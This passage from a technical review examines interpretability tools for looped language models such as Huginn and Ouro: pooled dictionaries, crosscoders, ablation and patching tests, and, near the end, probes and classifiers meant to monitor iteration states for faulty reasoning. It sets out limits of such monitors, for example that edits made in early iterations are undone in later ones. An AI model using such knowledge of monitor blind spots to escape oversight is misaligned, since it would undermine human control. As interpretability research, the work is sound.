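A neuron in the shared block might respond to mentions of France. It takes the dot product of the normalised state and its input weights $\mathbf{w}$, which are the same at every iteration. If the model represented France along $\mathbf{w}$ at iteration 2 and along a perpendicular direction at iteration 12, the neuron would respond only at iteration 2. To keep using this neuron, the model has to keep France in a direction the neuron responds to. The neuron's output weights don't change either, so it writes to the state along the same direction each time.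 In an ordinary transformer, the next layer has its own neurons and can read and write France differently.

This makes a constant direction efficient, but not necessary. The block has thousands of neurons, and training could use some for early iterations and others for late ones. Some looped models also contain several small networks, called experts, and *How to Loop Your Transformer* notes that these models can select different experts at different loops. When they do, the weights that read the state change too. Huginn and Ouro run all their weights at every iteration, so the argument for a constant direction is stronger for them.

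The argument applies only to states at the same layer position, because each layer in the block has its own weights. In Huginn, the outputs of R1 to R3 decoded to digits through the logit lens, but the output of R4 looked like gibberish. The natural design is therefore to train one dictionary per layer position on states pooled over iterations.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on the states from every layer of Pythia, a family of ordinary language models. It reconstructed the states about as well as separate autoencoders for each layer did. If one dictionary can cover layers with different weights, covering repeated passes through the same weights should be easier.

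### The same weights can receive very different states

In Ouro, the first layer receives the encoding of the current token at the start of loop 1 and a state close to a prediction of the next token at the start of loop 2. If similar directions represent "Paris" in both states, the same feature means "this word is Paris" in the first and "the next word is probably Paris" in the second. A dictionary could then reconstruct both states well even though the feature's label is right for only one of them.

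Huginn's first iteration has a different problem, because the state starts as random noise. No small set of features can describe noise in 5,280 dimensions, so a dictionary will probably have a high error wherever much of the noise remains, even if it was trained on the first iteration alone.

The amount of work the model does in each loop may also vary. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow an eight-step path through a graph in eight loops. The decoded position advanced mostly one node per loop in one walk and mostly two in another. A feature for "node 7" could keep its meaning in both walks, but a feature labelled "third step" because it was active in loop 3 of the first walk would be mislabelled for the second.

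Measurements of such shifts exist for diffusion models, which generate images by applying one network repeatedly to remove noise. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on such a model. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of a layer's small neural network from its input. The small network has the same weights at every denoising step and doesn't receive the step number itself, so only its inputs shift. The transcoders for the part of the model that handles text still had twice the error, or needed several times as many active features, unless they received a correction for the step $t$:

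$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mod}} = \mathbf{x} \odot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. This is the best available evidence against a plain pooled dictionary. But the diffusion model itself rescales those inputs by an amount that depends on the step. Huginn and Ouro don't do this, so the shift could be smaller in looped language models.

A pooled dictionary can also be useful even if it isn't the best possible fit. *SAeUron* (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from every denoising step, without giving them the step number, and removed chosen concepts from the generated images by suppressing a few features. If a looped model needed the correction, it would add few parameters. A separate scale and shift for each of Ouro's four loops would add 16,384 parameters to a dictionary with about 34 million.

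### One per iteration, one pooled, or one trained jointly

A separate dictionary for each iteration can fit that iteration closely. But feature 412 in the loop-2 dictionary has no connection with feature 412 in the loop-3 dictionary, so an analyst has to match features across dictionaries afterwards. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out that separate dictionaries for different layers can use capacity on the same carried-forward information. Huginn's states hardly change in its late iterations, so separate dictionaries there would learn almost the same features many times.

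A pooled dictionary comes from training one autoencoder on the states from all iterations, with each state as a separate example. Each state gets its own list of feature activations, so an observer can see when a feature switches on and off during a run.

A crosscoder reads several iterations together and produces one list for all of them. With TopK, and with $t$ running over the iterations, it computes

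$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_t = W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

Each feature has a separate direction at every iteration, but only one activation. The costs below assume four features for each number in the state, and count only the encoder and decoder matrices:

| Design | Ouro-2.6B: dictionaries | Ouro-2.6B: features | Ouro-2.6B: weights | Huginn block, 16 iterations: dictionaries | Huginn block: features | Huginn block: weights |
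|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per iteration | 192 | 1.57 million | 6.4 billion | 64 | 1.35 million | 14.3 billion |
| Pooled | 48 | 393,000 | 1.6 billion | 4 | 84,000 | 0.9 billion |
| Crosscoder | 48 | 393,000 | 6.4 billion | 4 | 84,000 | 14.3 billion |

Pooling cuts the number of features that need labels by a factor of 4 for Ouro and 16 for Huginn. The reduction is smaller if the pooled dictionary needs more features to cover more varied states, and it disappears if the iterations have no features in common. A crosscoder reduces the number of labels by the same factor, but it needs as many weights as a separate dictionary for each iteration.

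*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a crosscoder on an 18-layer model had a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. This comparison favours the crosscoder because each of its features has a direction for every layer it covers, and so has many more weights than an autoencoder feature.

The crosscoder has two drawbacks for monitoring. It needs the states from all iterations before it can compute $\mathbf{z}$, so a monitor that uses it can't raise an alarm at loop 2 of 4. It also gives each feature a fixed time course, because one activation has to cover all the loops. If "node 7" is active at loop 3 in one question and at loop 5 in another, the crosscoder needs a separate feature for each case, while a pooled dictionary needs only one for both.

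A crosscoder would still be a good research tool, because its directions can differ from loop to loop. If the loop-2 and loop-4 directions of most features are nearly parallel, the argument for a shared dictionary is right, at least for those loops. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the lengths of the directions across checkpoints of a model in training to find out which features the checkpoints share, and the same method would work for iterations. A feature whose direction has length zero at every loop but one belongs only to that loop. According to *fmxcoders* (2026), nothing in a crosscoder's reconstruction loss discourages such features, so researchers have to check how many there are.

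### Reconstruction error, iteration by iteration

A pooled dictionary should reconstruct the states at each iteration about as well as a dictionary of the same size trained on that iteration alone. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. For iteration $t$, with mean state $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t$, it is

$$\text{FVU}_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_t \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_t \rVert^2}$$

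Averaging the error over iterations can hide poor reconstruction in a few of them. Suppose a dictionary for Huginn leaves 60% of the variance unexplained in each of the first two iterations and 10% in each later one. The average is about 16% over 16 iterations and 13% over 32, although the early states are reconstructed equally badly in both cases. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found a similar imbalance across layers, where every crosscoder reconstructed the deeper layers less faithfully.

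Using each iteration's own mean also matters because Ouro's states drift from loop to loop, so the pooled variance includes the differences between the loops' average states. If those differences made up 75% of the pooled variance, a dictionary that encoded only which loop a state came from would explain 75% of it.

Massive activations, a few extremely large values in the state, distort the measure further. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten ordinary language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. An autoencoder gets an excellent score by reproducing this direction, whatever else it misses. If the direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

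$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

Their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. They recommend removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. The retrofitted Llama probably needs this correction, but Huginn may not, because its normalisation prevents massive activations.

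### Features that are active at only one iteration

A pooled dictionary could reconstruct every iteration well by splitting into four separate dictionaries, one for each of Ouro's loops. We would then expect many features to be active in only one loop, whatever the token. But a shared feature can also be active in only one loop for a given token, as in the "node 7" example, so the test has to compare each feature's activity across tokens.

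Lawson and colleagues devised a suitable measure for layers. They treat a feature's activations at different layers as a distribution over layers and compute its variance, both for each token and for all tokens together. The same measure can be applied to loops. A feature that is active only in loop 2 for half its tokens and only in loop 4 for the rest has a variance of 0 for each token and 1 overall. A feature that always splits its activation evenly between loops 2 and 4 has a variance of 1 both for each token and overall. Unlike these two, a feature that is only ever active in loop 2 is private to one loop, and both its variances are 0.

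In Pythia, the variance in a feature's active layer within single tokens was only about 1% of its overall variance. So each feature was usually active at a single layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected features to switch on and stay on. A looped model might show the same pattern as Pythia, with iterations in place of layers, and that would be compatible with sharing one dictionary.

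To avoid the tail blindness that Zhang and colleagues describe, the test should exclude iterations after the state has settled.

### Labels that hold at other iterations

To test whether a feature's label holds across loops, one can write the label using only examples from loop 4 and check whether it predicts when the feature is active in loop 2. If the label "mentions of Italy" predicts the feature's activations well in loop 4 but no better than chance in loop 2, the feature needs a separate label for each loop.

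Comparing separately trained dictionaries is less reliable, because two autoencoders trained on the same states can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that only 30% of features matched between two runs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting values. If dictionaries for loops 2 and 3 of Ouro shared 30% of their features, that alone wouldn't show that the loops mostly use different features, because two dictionaries trained on loop 2 might share just as few. A fair comparison needs to measure the overlap both between loops and between dictionaries trained on the same loop.

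The features with the largest effect on the model can be the least repeatable. In five of the models with massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The autoencoders had reconstructed the dominant direction from a different set of features each time. An auditor who labelled the most important features first would spend much of the effort on features specific to one training run.

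### Putting the reconstruction back into the loop

A dictionary may reconstruct most of a state and still miss the part the model needs. One can test for this by replacing the state with its reconstruction during a run and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

In a looped model, later iterations can correct the error from a bad reconstruction. Since Huginn recomputes its content from the prompt at every pass, a bad reconstruction at iteration 3 of 16 might hardly change the output. The test should replace the states with their reconstructions at every iteration, and also at the last one alone, where no further pass can correct the error. Replacing them at every iteration can have effects that single replacements don't predict, as Poduval and colleagues note for the layers of ordinary models. In a loop, the same dictionary's errors also go back into the layers that produced the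 state.

### Dictionaries for a recurrent puzzle solver

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states; it isn't a language model. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on these states, then removed either the 50 most active features or 50 random ones. Accuracy on Sudoku cells fell by 3.63 points without the most active features and 3.40 without the random ones. The share of valid maze paths fell by 2.99 and 3.35 points, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they conclude that the computation is spread widely over the state.

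Another experiment tested whether the model's shortened training gradient was responsible. In a version trained with gradients through more of the recurrence, removing the most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 29.64 points, and removing random features lowered it by 29.63.

Such close agreement suggests that imperfect reconstruction could account for almost the whole drop. Rodrigues and Kang compare each result with a run without any intervention. If that run used the original states, both figures include the damage from reconstruction, which is the same no matter which features they remove. Delisle and Tan avoid this problem by comparing with a run that uses the full reconstruction. Ranking features by activation may also have picked the wrong ones, since a strongly active feature needn't affect the answer much. Rodrigues and Kang suggest ranking by estimated effect, and list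 dictionaries that span several steps as future work.

### Counting concepts across the iterations

The nearest measurements on looped language models come from Wang and Reid, who used a dictionary that needs no training. Its entries come from the Jacobian lens. For a token $\tau$ with row $\mathbf{u}_\tau$ in the output matrix, the entry at virtual layer $v$ is

$$\mathbf{a}_\tau = \frac{J_v^{\top}\mathbf{u}_\tau}{\lVert J_v^{\top}\mathbf{u}_\tau \rVert}$$

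To describe a state, their program picks the entry that best matches it, fits a nonnegative coefficient, and subtracts the scaled entry. It then picks the best match for what is left, refits all the coefficients, and repeats this up to 50 times. A token counts as present if it is among the first 25 picks and its coefficient is at least 5% of the state's length. Adding up these counts over layers and text positions gives a concept inventory.

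Wang and Reid asked Ouro-2.6B which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and it correctly answered the Italian lira. The count for "Italy" rose with every loop, from 177 to 390. The count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in loop 2 and fell to 188 by loop 4. The same trends appeared under all twelve combinations of settings they tried, and in a simpler count of the lens's top eight tokens.

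The counts suggest but don't establish that Ouro started with the wrong answer and then replaced it with the concept it needed. They cover the reply as well as the question, so some of the rise in "Italy" could come from positions where Ouro was writing "Italian" or had already written it. Counts from the question alone would be more convincing. The result also comes from a single prompt.

Huginn answered the same question with the euro. Its count for "Italy" and related words was 5 over the whole run, which suggests that it never identified the country. It correctly answered an easier question about what the largest land animal eats. For that question, the count of relevant words was 5 in the first stretch of layers as long as one iteration, stayed between 31 and 44 from about iteration 4 to iteration 15, and jumped to 92 in the coda. A flat total fits Wang and Reid's view that Huginn keeps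 the same concepts readable throughout, but the total could also have stayed flat while some words replaced others.

With 50 entries, the inventory explains only 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states and 10.2% in Huginn's. The rest may include features that no single word expresses, which a sparse autoencoder could in principle find.

It also doesn't show that one dictionary works at every iteration, because Wang and Reid rebuild the entries for each virtual layer. The direction labeled "Italy" can therefore change from loop to loop. In Huginn's later iterations, the directions must be almost constant, since the lenses that produce them are nearly identical. For Ouro, one could describe the loop-2 states with the loop-4 entries and measure how much less variance they explain than the loop-2 entries do. Wang and Reid already have the lenses for this, so as a first test it would take much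 less compute than training 48 autoencoders.

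## Do the readouts show what the model actually uses?

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from ordinary transformers that complete sequences of nested brackets. Choosing the right closing bracket requires the type of the last bracket still open, but not the number of open brackets. A probe could still estimate that number from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets.

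Readouts of looped models can mislead in the same way. When "Tokyo" becomes readable in Huginn's third iteration, later iterations may or may not use it to reach the answer. Finding out requires changing the state during a run and checking whether the output changes.

Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a direction of length 1 that represents a concept. Ablation removes the concept from the state $\mathbf{h}$, and steering adds it with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

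$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Patching replaces all or part of the state with values recorded on another prompt, called the donor. In models with input injection, one can also keep the state unchanged and swap the encoded prompt that the block receives.

These tests can mislead too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main risks of patching. The edit may create a state the model never reaches in normal use, or change several correlated variables at once. It may also have no effect because other circuits do the same job. Looping adds another risk, because later iterations can undo an edit's effect before it reaches the output.

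### Ouro's later loops can undo an edit

Wang and Reid gave Ouro-2.6B questions that depend on an unstated concept and replaced that concept with another, using the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to the two words. In the boot riddle, for example, replacing "Italy" with "Japan" should change the currency to the yen. They edited the middle layers of one or more loops, at every token position, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the new concept implies:

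| Loops edited | All 192 trials | Countries (48) | Months (48) | Animals (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 14 (7%) | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The remaining 48 trials used numbers, and no edit changed those answers. Editing loop 3 alone worked in 29% of all trials. The best result, 38%, is close to the 42% on the ordinary model Qwen3.6-27B. The 38% understates the effect of the edits, because Ouro answered only two thirds of the questions correctly without any edit.

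Early and late edits failed for different reasons. When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer had typically risen to rank 7 by the end of that loop, but it fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4, and the original answer returned to first place. No later loop can undo an edit to loop 4, but the original answer was already in first place when that loop began, and the failed edits raised the new answer only to about rank 11.

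For months and animals, editing all three loops succeeded in 40 of 96 trials, while editing loop 2 alone succeeded in 9. For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as editing all three. Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit must span every remaining loop therefore fits months and animals but not countries. They suggest that the difference depends on how distinct the lens directions within a category are, since the directions for months are much more alike (average cosine 0.67) than those for countries (0.36). But edits to animals faded even though the directions for animals are nearly as distinct as those for countries (0.39), so why countries differ remains unexplained.

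If an auditor tests a reading from loop 2 by editing only that loop, the answer will often stay the same. Loop 3 may have restored the edited concept, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reading was irrelevant.

### Huginn works its answer out again from the prompt

The same experiment on Huginn succeeded in only 25 of 192 trials, partly because Huginn answered just 28 of 64 questions correctly without an edit. Wang and Reid edited three stretches of iterations, each with the lens aimed at the end of that stretch. Editing only the last stretch gave the same successes in each category as editing all three. Editing only the middle stretch, which ends at iteration 12 of 16, succeeded 5 times, so an edit that stopped four iterations before the end had almost no effect.

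They attribute this to the lens's limited range, since its directions are valid only within about two iterations of its target. But the edit that ended at iteration 12 used the lens aimed at iteration 12, so the lens's directions should have been valid when the edit was made. Huginn's lenses are also nearly identical from one late iteration to the next. More likely, the edit worked briefly, and the following iterations then restored the original concept from the prompt.

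"Tokyo" stays readable from the third iteration to the last. Huginn could be storing the answer in its state or working it out again at each iteration. A readout looks the same in both cases, but changing the prompt partway through should distinguish them. If the state stores the answer, changing the prompt after the answer appears should have little effect.

Wang and Reid first weakened the prompt by multiplying its encoding by a factor $\alpha$ from a chosen iteration onwards. With $\alpha = 0.75$, Huginn still produced its original next token on at least seven of eight prompts. With $\alpha = 0.25$ or less, it produced that token on none of them, even when the prompt was weakened only for the last four of 16 iterations. When they cut the prompt completely, as described earlier, the answer's rank fell sharply within one iteration.

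This is evidence against storage, but the missing input could have destroyed a stored answer. Swapping the prompt largely avoids this problem because the block always receives a normal prompt. Huginn still switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations.

If Huginn stored its answer and overwrote it when a new prompt arrived, the answer should have survived the cut, when nothing arrived to replace it. Each experiment addresses a weakness in the other, and together they make continuous recomputation the best explanation of the results on these prompts.

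Huginn's training is consistent with this, since it favours a block that reaches the same state from any starting point. After a swap at iteration 12, the old state is in effect an unusual starting point for a four-iteration run on the new prompt, and four iterations are enough for many easy facts.

Recomputation can't fully explain how Huginn solves harder problems, though. In the addition example that von Busch decoded, a digit of Huginn's answer changed at iteration 23. The block and the prompt are the same at every iteration, so only the state can have caused the change. Huginn must therefore carry some progress forward over many iterations. Swapping the prompt in the middle of a long calculation would show how much of this progress survives, but the published swaps all use short factual prompts.

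Removing an unwanted concept from an early iteration of Huginn is unlikely to be enough for oversight, because the model will recompute the concept in later iterations as long as the prompt gives rise to it.

### Removing one direction and removing ten

Wang and Reid also ablated concepts and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. They first removed the single lens direction for the concept a question was about. They then removed ten directions at once, choosing for each layer and position the ten that best reconstructed the state. In the table, "early only" means loop 2 for Ouro and the stretch ending at iteration 12 for Huginn.

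| Directions removed | Where | Ouro-2.6B: answers kept of 42 | Huginn: answers kept of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All edited loops or stretches | 30 | 17 |
| One | Early only | 42 | 28 |
| One | Last only | 32 | 17 |
| Ten | All edited loops or stretches | 0 | 1 |
| Ten | Early only | 6 | 27 |
| Ten | Last only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten, for random words | All edited loops or stretches | 37 | 26 |

Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop changed no answers, but removing ten left only 6 of 42 correct. Someone who ran only the one-direction test would conclude that Ouro doesn't need what loop 2 holds about the concept.

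The likely reason is redundancy. Deleting "Italy" from the state may leave related content such as "Rome" or "lira", which loop 3 can use to recover the country. Deleting the related content too leaves loop 3 with too little information to do this. Ablating a single direction can therefore have no effect even when the model depends on the concept.

The control for the wider ablation is weak, however. Wang and Reid selected the ten directions to reconstruct the state, so although these account for only a small share of its variance, they probably account for more than ten directions for random words do. Some of the damage may come from removing more of the state. A better control would delete an equally large part of the state that is unrelated to these concepts.

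In Huginn, the wider ablation destroyed every answer when applied to the last stretch, but only one of 28 when applied to the stretch before it, so Huginn can recover from severe damage in four iterations. Ouro couldn't recover from the damage to loop 2, even with two loops left. This fits their designs, because Huginn receives the prompt again at each iteration, while Ouro has only the damaged state.

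### Huginn's 98% and 0 of 97

Two other experiments by Wang and Reid gave opposite results on Huginn. In the first, they took a concept that the model had already computed and was about to write, and swapped it for another. The new concept appeared among Huginn's top five tokens in 124 of 126 cases (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. In the second, they added a concept that the model was not computing and checked whether the model would report it. On Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any injection strength. The injections had some effect, though, as the strongest improved the median rank from about 40,700 to 16,300. Ouro put the injected concept first in 31% of cases, while Qwen failed as Huginn did.

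They attribute Ouro's success to deep supervision, because Ouro is the only one of the three models whose output head was trained on every loop. That may be the reason, but the models also differ in size, data and architecture.

Huginn's two results are also hard to compare because the edits changed different sets of token positions. The swap changed the state at every position, including the last, where the model produces its answer. The injection changed only the positions of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry the new concept to the last position. Huginn may therefore have failed because the concept was new to the computation, because attention had to carry it that far, or both. Injecting new concepts at the last position as well would help separate these explanations.

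The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the lens direction for a word tends by construction to raise that word's score. A swap close to the output can therefore change the next word without affecting any reasoning. When the new concept had to pass through a further step to change the answer, Huginn's answer changed to match it in only 13% of trials, and in 5 of 90 on a separate set of two-step questions. Huginn's low accuracy without edits explains part of this. Still, these results are much better evidence that the lens can control the model's next word than that it finds the concepts the model reasons with.

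### Patching models whose steps are known

Testing whether a model uses an intermediate result is easier when the correct result is known. Sesodia and colleagues ran such a test on a task that involves following links around a cycle of nodes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) and *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) used chains of relations between entities. In all three studies, the donor prompt started from a different point, and the test was whether the patched model would then give the donor's answer.

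| Study | Task | Looped model | State replaced | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesodia and colleagues | 6 steps around a 16-node cycle given in the prompt | 4 layers × 8 iterations, 3.2 million parameters | All of it, at the answer position | 100% from iteration 2 on, in two of three training runs |
| Liang and colleagues | 14 steps through a knowledge graph | 3 layers, width 256, trained on up to 11 steps | All of it, at the fifth step's position | 73% |
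| Massoli and colleagues | 10 steps through facts stored in the weights | 4 layers × 6 iterations, width 768 | Only the part that encodes the entity, at one position | 79–97% at iterations 2 to 5 |

A patch can succeed without showing that the model uses an intermediate step, because if the donor has already finished, the patch copies its final answer. This may have happened in the third training run of Sesodia and colleagues, where the donor's answer fully replaced the original answer only after the sixth iteration of a six-step question.

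They also tried a stricter test with a donor that had a different cycle. If the copied state contained only the current node, the model should continue from that node along its own cycle. It did so in only one of five training runs. In the others, the state may also have contained information about the donor's cycle, or held the node in a form that works only with the donor's prompt. Their models rely on the copied states, but for most of the models it is unproven that each iteration simply applies a "next node" rule to a stored node.

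Massoli and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a looped model uses what a probe reads. They trained probes to identify the entity reached so far and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions those probes use. Their patch changes only that part of the state:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + P\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{donor}} - \mathbf{h})$$

At iterations 2 to 5, this produced the donor's answer 67 to 82 percentage points more often than replacing an equally large part of the state along random directions. At iteration 1, the random patch worked in 51% of cases, so we can conclude little from that iteration. Patching from a donor that had reached the same entity by a different route left the original answer unchanged in more than 99.5% of cases. The patch therefore seems to transfer the identity of the entity and little else that matters to the answer.

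The effect also spread in the order one would expect if the model continued the chain from the new entity. One iteration after a patch at iterations 2 to 4, probes identified each of the donor's next two entities in 81% to 98% of cases. The model's final prediction almost never changed before the fifth iteration. This pattern rules out a direct copy of the answer. However, all of these patches used one trained model on one synthetic task.

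### Readable but no longer usable

In one of the two looped designs that Liang and colleagues studied, the model can use an entity it has just computed as the starting point for the next step. After more iterations, the entity is still readable, but the model can hardly use it. The output head still decoded the old state correctly in 96.9% of cases, while the model's score for producing the right next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the old state, computed from the average difference between fresh and old states, raised the score to 0.698. Subtracting that direction from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031.

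A probe trained to identify the entity would not detect this difference. Similarly, in Sesodia and colleagues' small model, probes could still detect a node for about two iterations after the model had moved past it, although the output head no longer favoured it. If a monitor detects several nodes in one state, the model may therefore no longer be using all of them.

A model can also answer correctly when no probe or lens finds the expected steps. In one training run with a two-layer block, Sesodia and colleagues could read the answer to an eight-step question by the tenth iteration, but they could never read the nodes for steps 2 to 7.

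Liang and colleagues explain how some tasks allow this. In one of theirs, the model repeatedly multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder modulo $M$:

$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\,x_k + 1) \bmod M$$

When $M = 50$ and $x_k = 10$, a running number of 3 leads to 31, and a running number of 8 leads to 81, which is also 31 modulo 50. A model with access to the next input therefore doesn't need to distinguish 3 from 8. When $M = 11$, the model can't merge two different running numbers unless the multiplier is 0 modulo 11, because any other multiplier gives them different results.

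The readouts fit this explanation. With $M = 50$, models solved sequences longer than in training, but most of the early running numbers were hard to decode. With $M = 11$, the successful model's states showed much more of the sequence. So if an auditor can't find the expected steps, the model may be solving a simpler problem with the same answer.

### The same patterns in models without recurrence

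A pattern in the hidden states may also be unrelated to the mechanism that researchers credit for it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Coconut and CODI, two methods of training a model to reason without text. Models trained with either method feed a hidden state back in as the input at the next position, in place of a token, and repeat this several times before they answer. These continuous thoughts extend across positions, while Huginn and Ouro repeat layers at the same position. The results therefore don't show how Huginn or Ouro reason, but the same testing method applies to them.

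Earlier work found that Coconut's thoughts seemed to search a graph level by level, with more and more probability on the nodes that lead to the target. CODI's thoughts seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. Aswal and colleagues retrained both models from GPT-2 small and added a control with Coconut's training schedule but no recurrence. The control received fixed tokens learned in training instead of hidden states from the previous step. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its states contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A version of Coconut that kept the recurrence but followed a different training schedule showed the reverse pattern, so the schedule seems to matter more for the search pattern than the recurrence does.

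They also removed the thoughts at test time:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, Coconut's thoughts looked convincingly like a search, but the model didn't need them. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts greatly hurt performance, though some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar format. The version of Coconut whose altered training schedule mixed other stages into each stage improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without its thoughts.

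Aswal and colleagues argue that the influence of a thought is a matter of degree. Even on the graph task, amplifying the directions to which Coconut's errors were most sensitive changed its answers, and amplifying random directions changed them less often. But they amplified these directions by up to 100 times, far beyond anything the model normally encounters, so the result shows that the thoughts can affect the answer but is weak evidence about whether they usually do.

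Sesodia and colleagues included such controls when they compared their looped model with an ordinary 32-layer model, in which the intermediate nodes became readable only near the end. So the task and probes don't produce gradual progress in every model. Gradual progress isn't unique to looping, though, because the ordinary model also showed it when its training loss included predictions from intermediate layers.

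Massoli and colleagues taught small looped models facts about up to 100,000 invented people, changing the training but not the architecture. With eight loops and the largest set of facts, when training scored only the last loop, the facts didn't become almost fully readable until towards the seventh. When training scored every loop and gave each its own normalisation, they were almost fully readable after the first. The final scores were practically the same. A fact that appears late in a readout therefore doesn't necessarily take many iterations to retrieve.

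The reversals that Cui and Ye observed in Huginn, where "echinoderm" overtakes "fish", still need a test of this kind. One could reset Huginn's hidden state to random noise shortly before a reversal and let it continue with the same prompt. If the reversal came at its usual iteration or soon after, the earlier iterations would have contributed little to it. If it was delayed by about as many iterations as the reset had erased, it would have depended on those iterations.

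## Can a monitor built on the iteration states catch faulty reasoning?

A monitor can be useful without showing how the model reasons. If hidden states differ consistently between runs that end in a wrong answer and other runs, a classifier can learn the difference and flag likely errors. The difference may be a side effect that plays no part in producing the answer, and so fail a causal test, but a monitor could still use it as long as it accompanied errors.

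### Training a probe on the iterations

To train a probe on iteration $t$, researchers record the state $\mathbf{h}_t$ in many runs and label each run, for example as right or wrong. They then fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t + b)$$

is close to 1 for runs with the property and close to 0 for the rest. They can fit a separate probe for each iteration, a pooled probe for all of them, or a trajectory probe that takes the states of several iterations together.

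A pooled probe needs the fewest labels, but it fails if the direction that encodes the property changes between iterations. If wrong runs score higher than right ones along some direction at iteration 2 and lower at iteration 4, the two differences cancel. This is a greater risk for Ouro, whose states keep drifting, than for Huginn's late iterations, which are nearly identical. A trajectory probe can also use how the state changes between iterations, but it can't produce a score until the last iteration it covers is complete.

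Labels are easy to get for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The alarm threshold needs more care because a monitor may apply it thousands of times. If a probe gives a false alarm on 1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, a 500-token answer triggers at least one false alarm 99% of the time. Most studies avoid this by averaging the states over the whole answer and classifying it once.

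### A classifier for Huginn's wrong answers

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier on the trajectories of Huginn's iteration states. They ran the model several times on each training question, using 32 iterations and a different random starting state each time, and labelled each run by whether its answer was correct. For each iteration, they averaged the states over all the answer's tokens, giving 32 vectors per run. The classifier, a two-layer transformer, takes these vectors in order and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

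The classifier they call lightweight has about 600 million weights, based on the sizes they give, which is a sixth as many as Huginn. It still takes little compute to run because it reads only 32 vectors per answer. It scores an answer in 0.08 seconds on one graphics processor, while Huginn takes 6 to 43 seconds to generate one.

The table gives the results on test questions. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The third column shows the accuracy of a monitor that always gives the more common verdict.

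| Dataset | Huginn's answers correct | Always the same verdict | Classifier accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 51.7% | 51.7% | 96.0% | 0.987 |
| GSM8K | 32.6% | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.884 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 27.8% | 72.2% | 79.0% | 0.807 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.3% | 0.671 |

The classifier's 79% accuracy on MBPP is only 7 points better than labeling every program wrong. On commonsense questions, the classifier is weak by either measure.

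Looping doesn't seem to make errors easier to detect. When Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on four ordinary models, with layers in place of iterations, its AUC on GSM8K was 0.85 to 0.87, close to Huginn's 0.88. On commonsense questions, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.77, higher than Huginn's.

### Hard questions or faulty runs?

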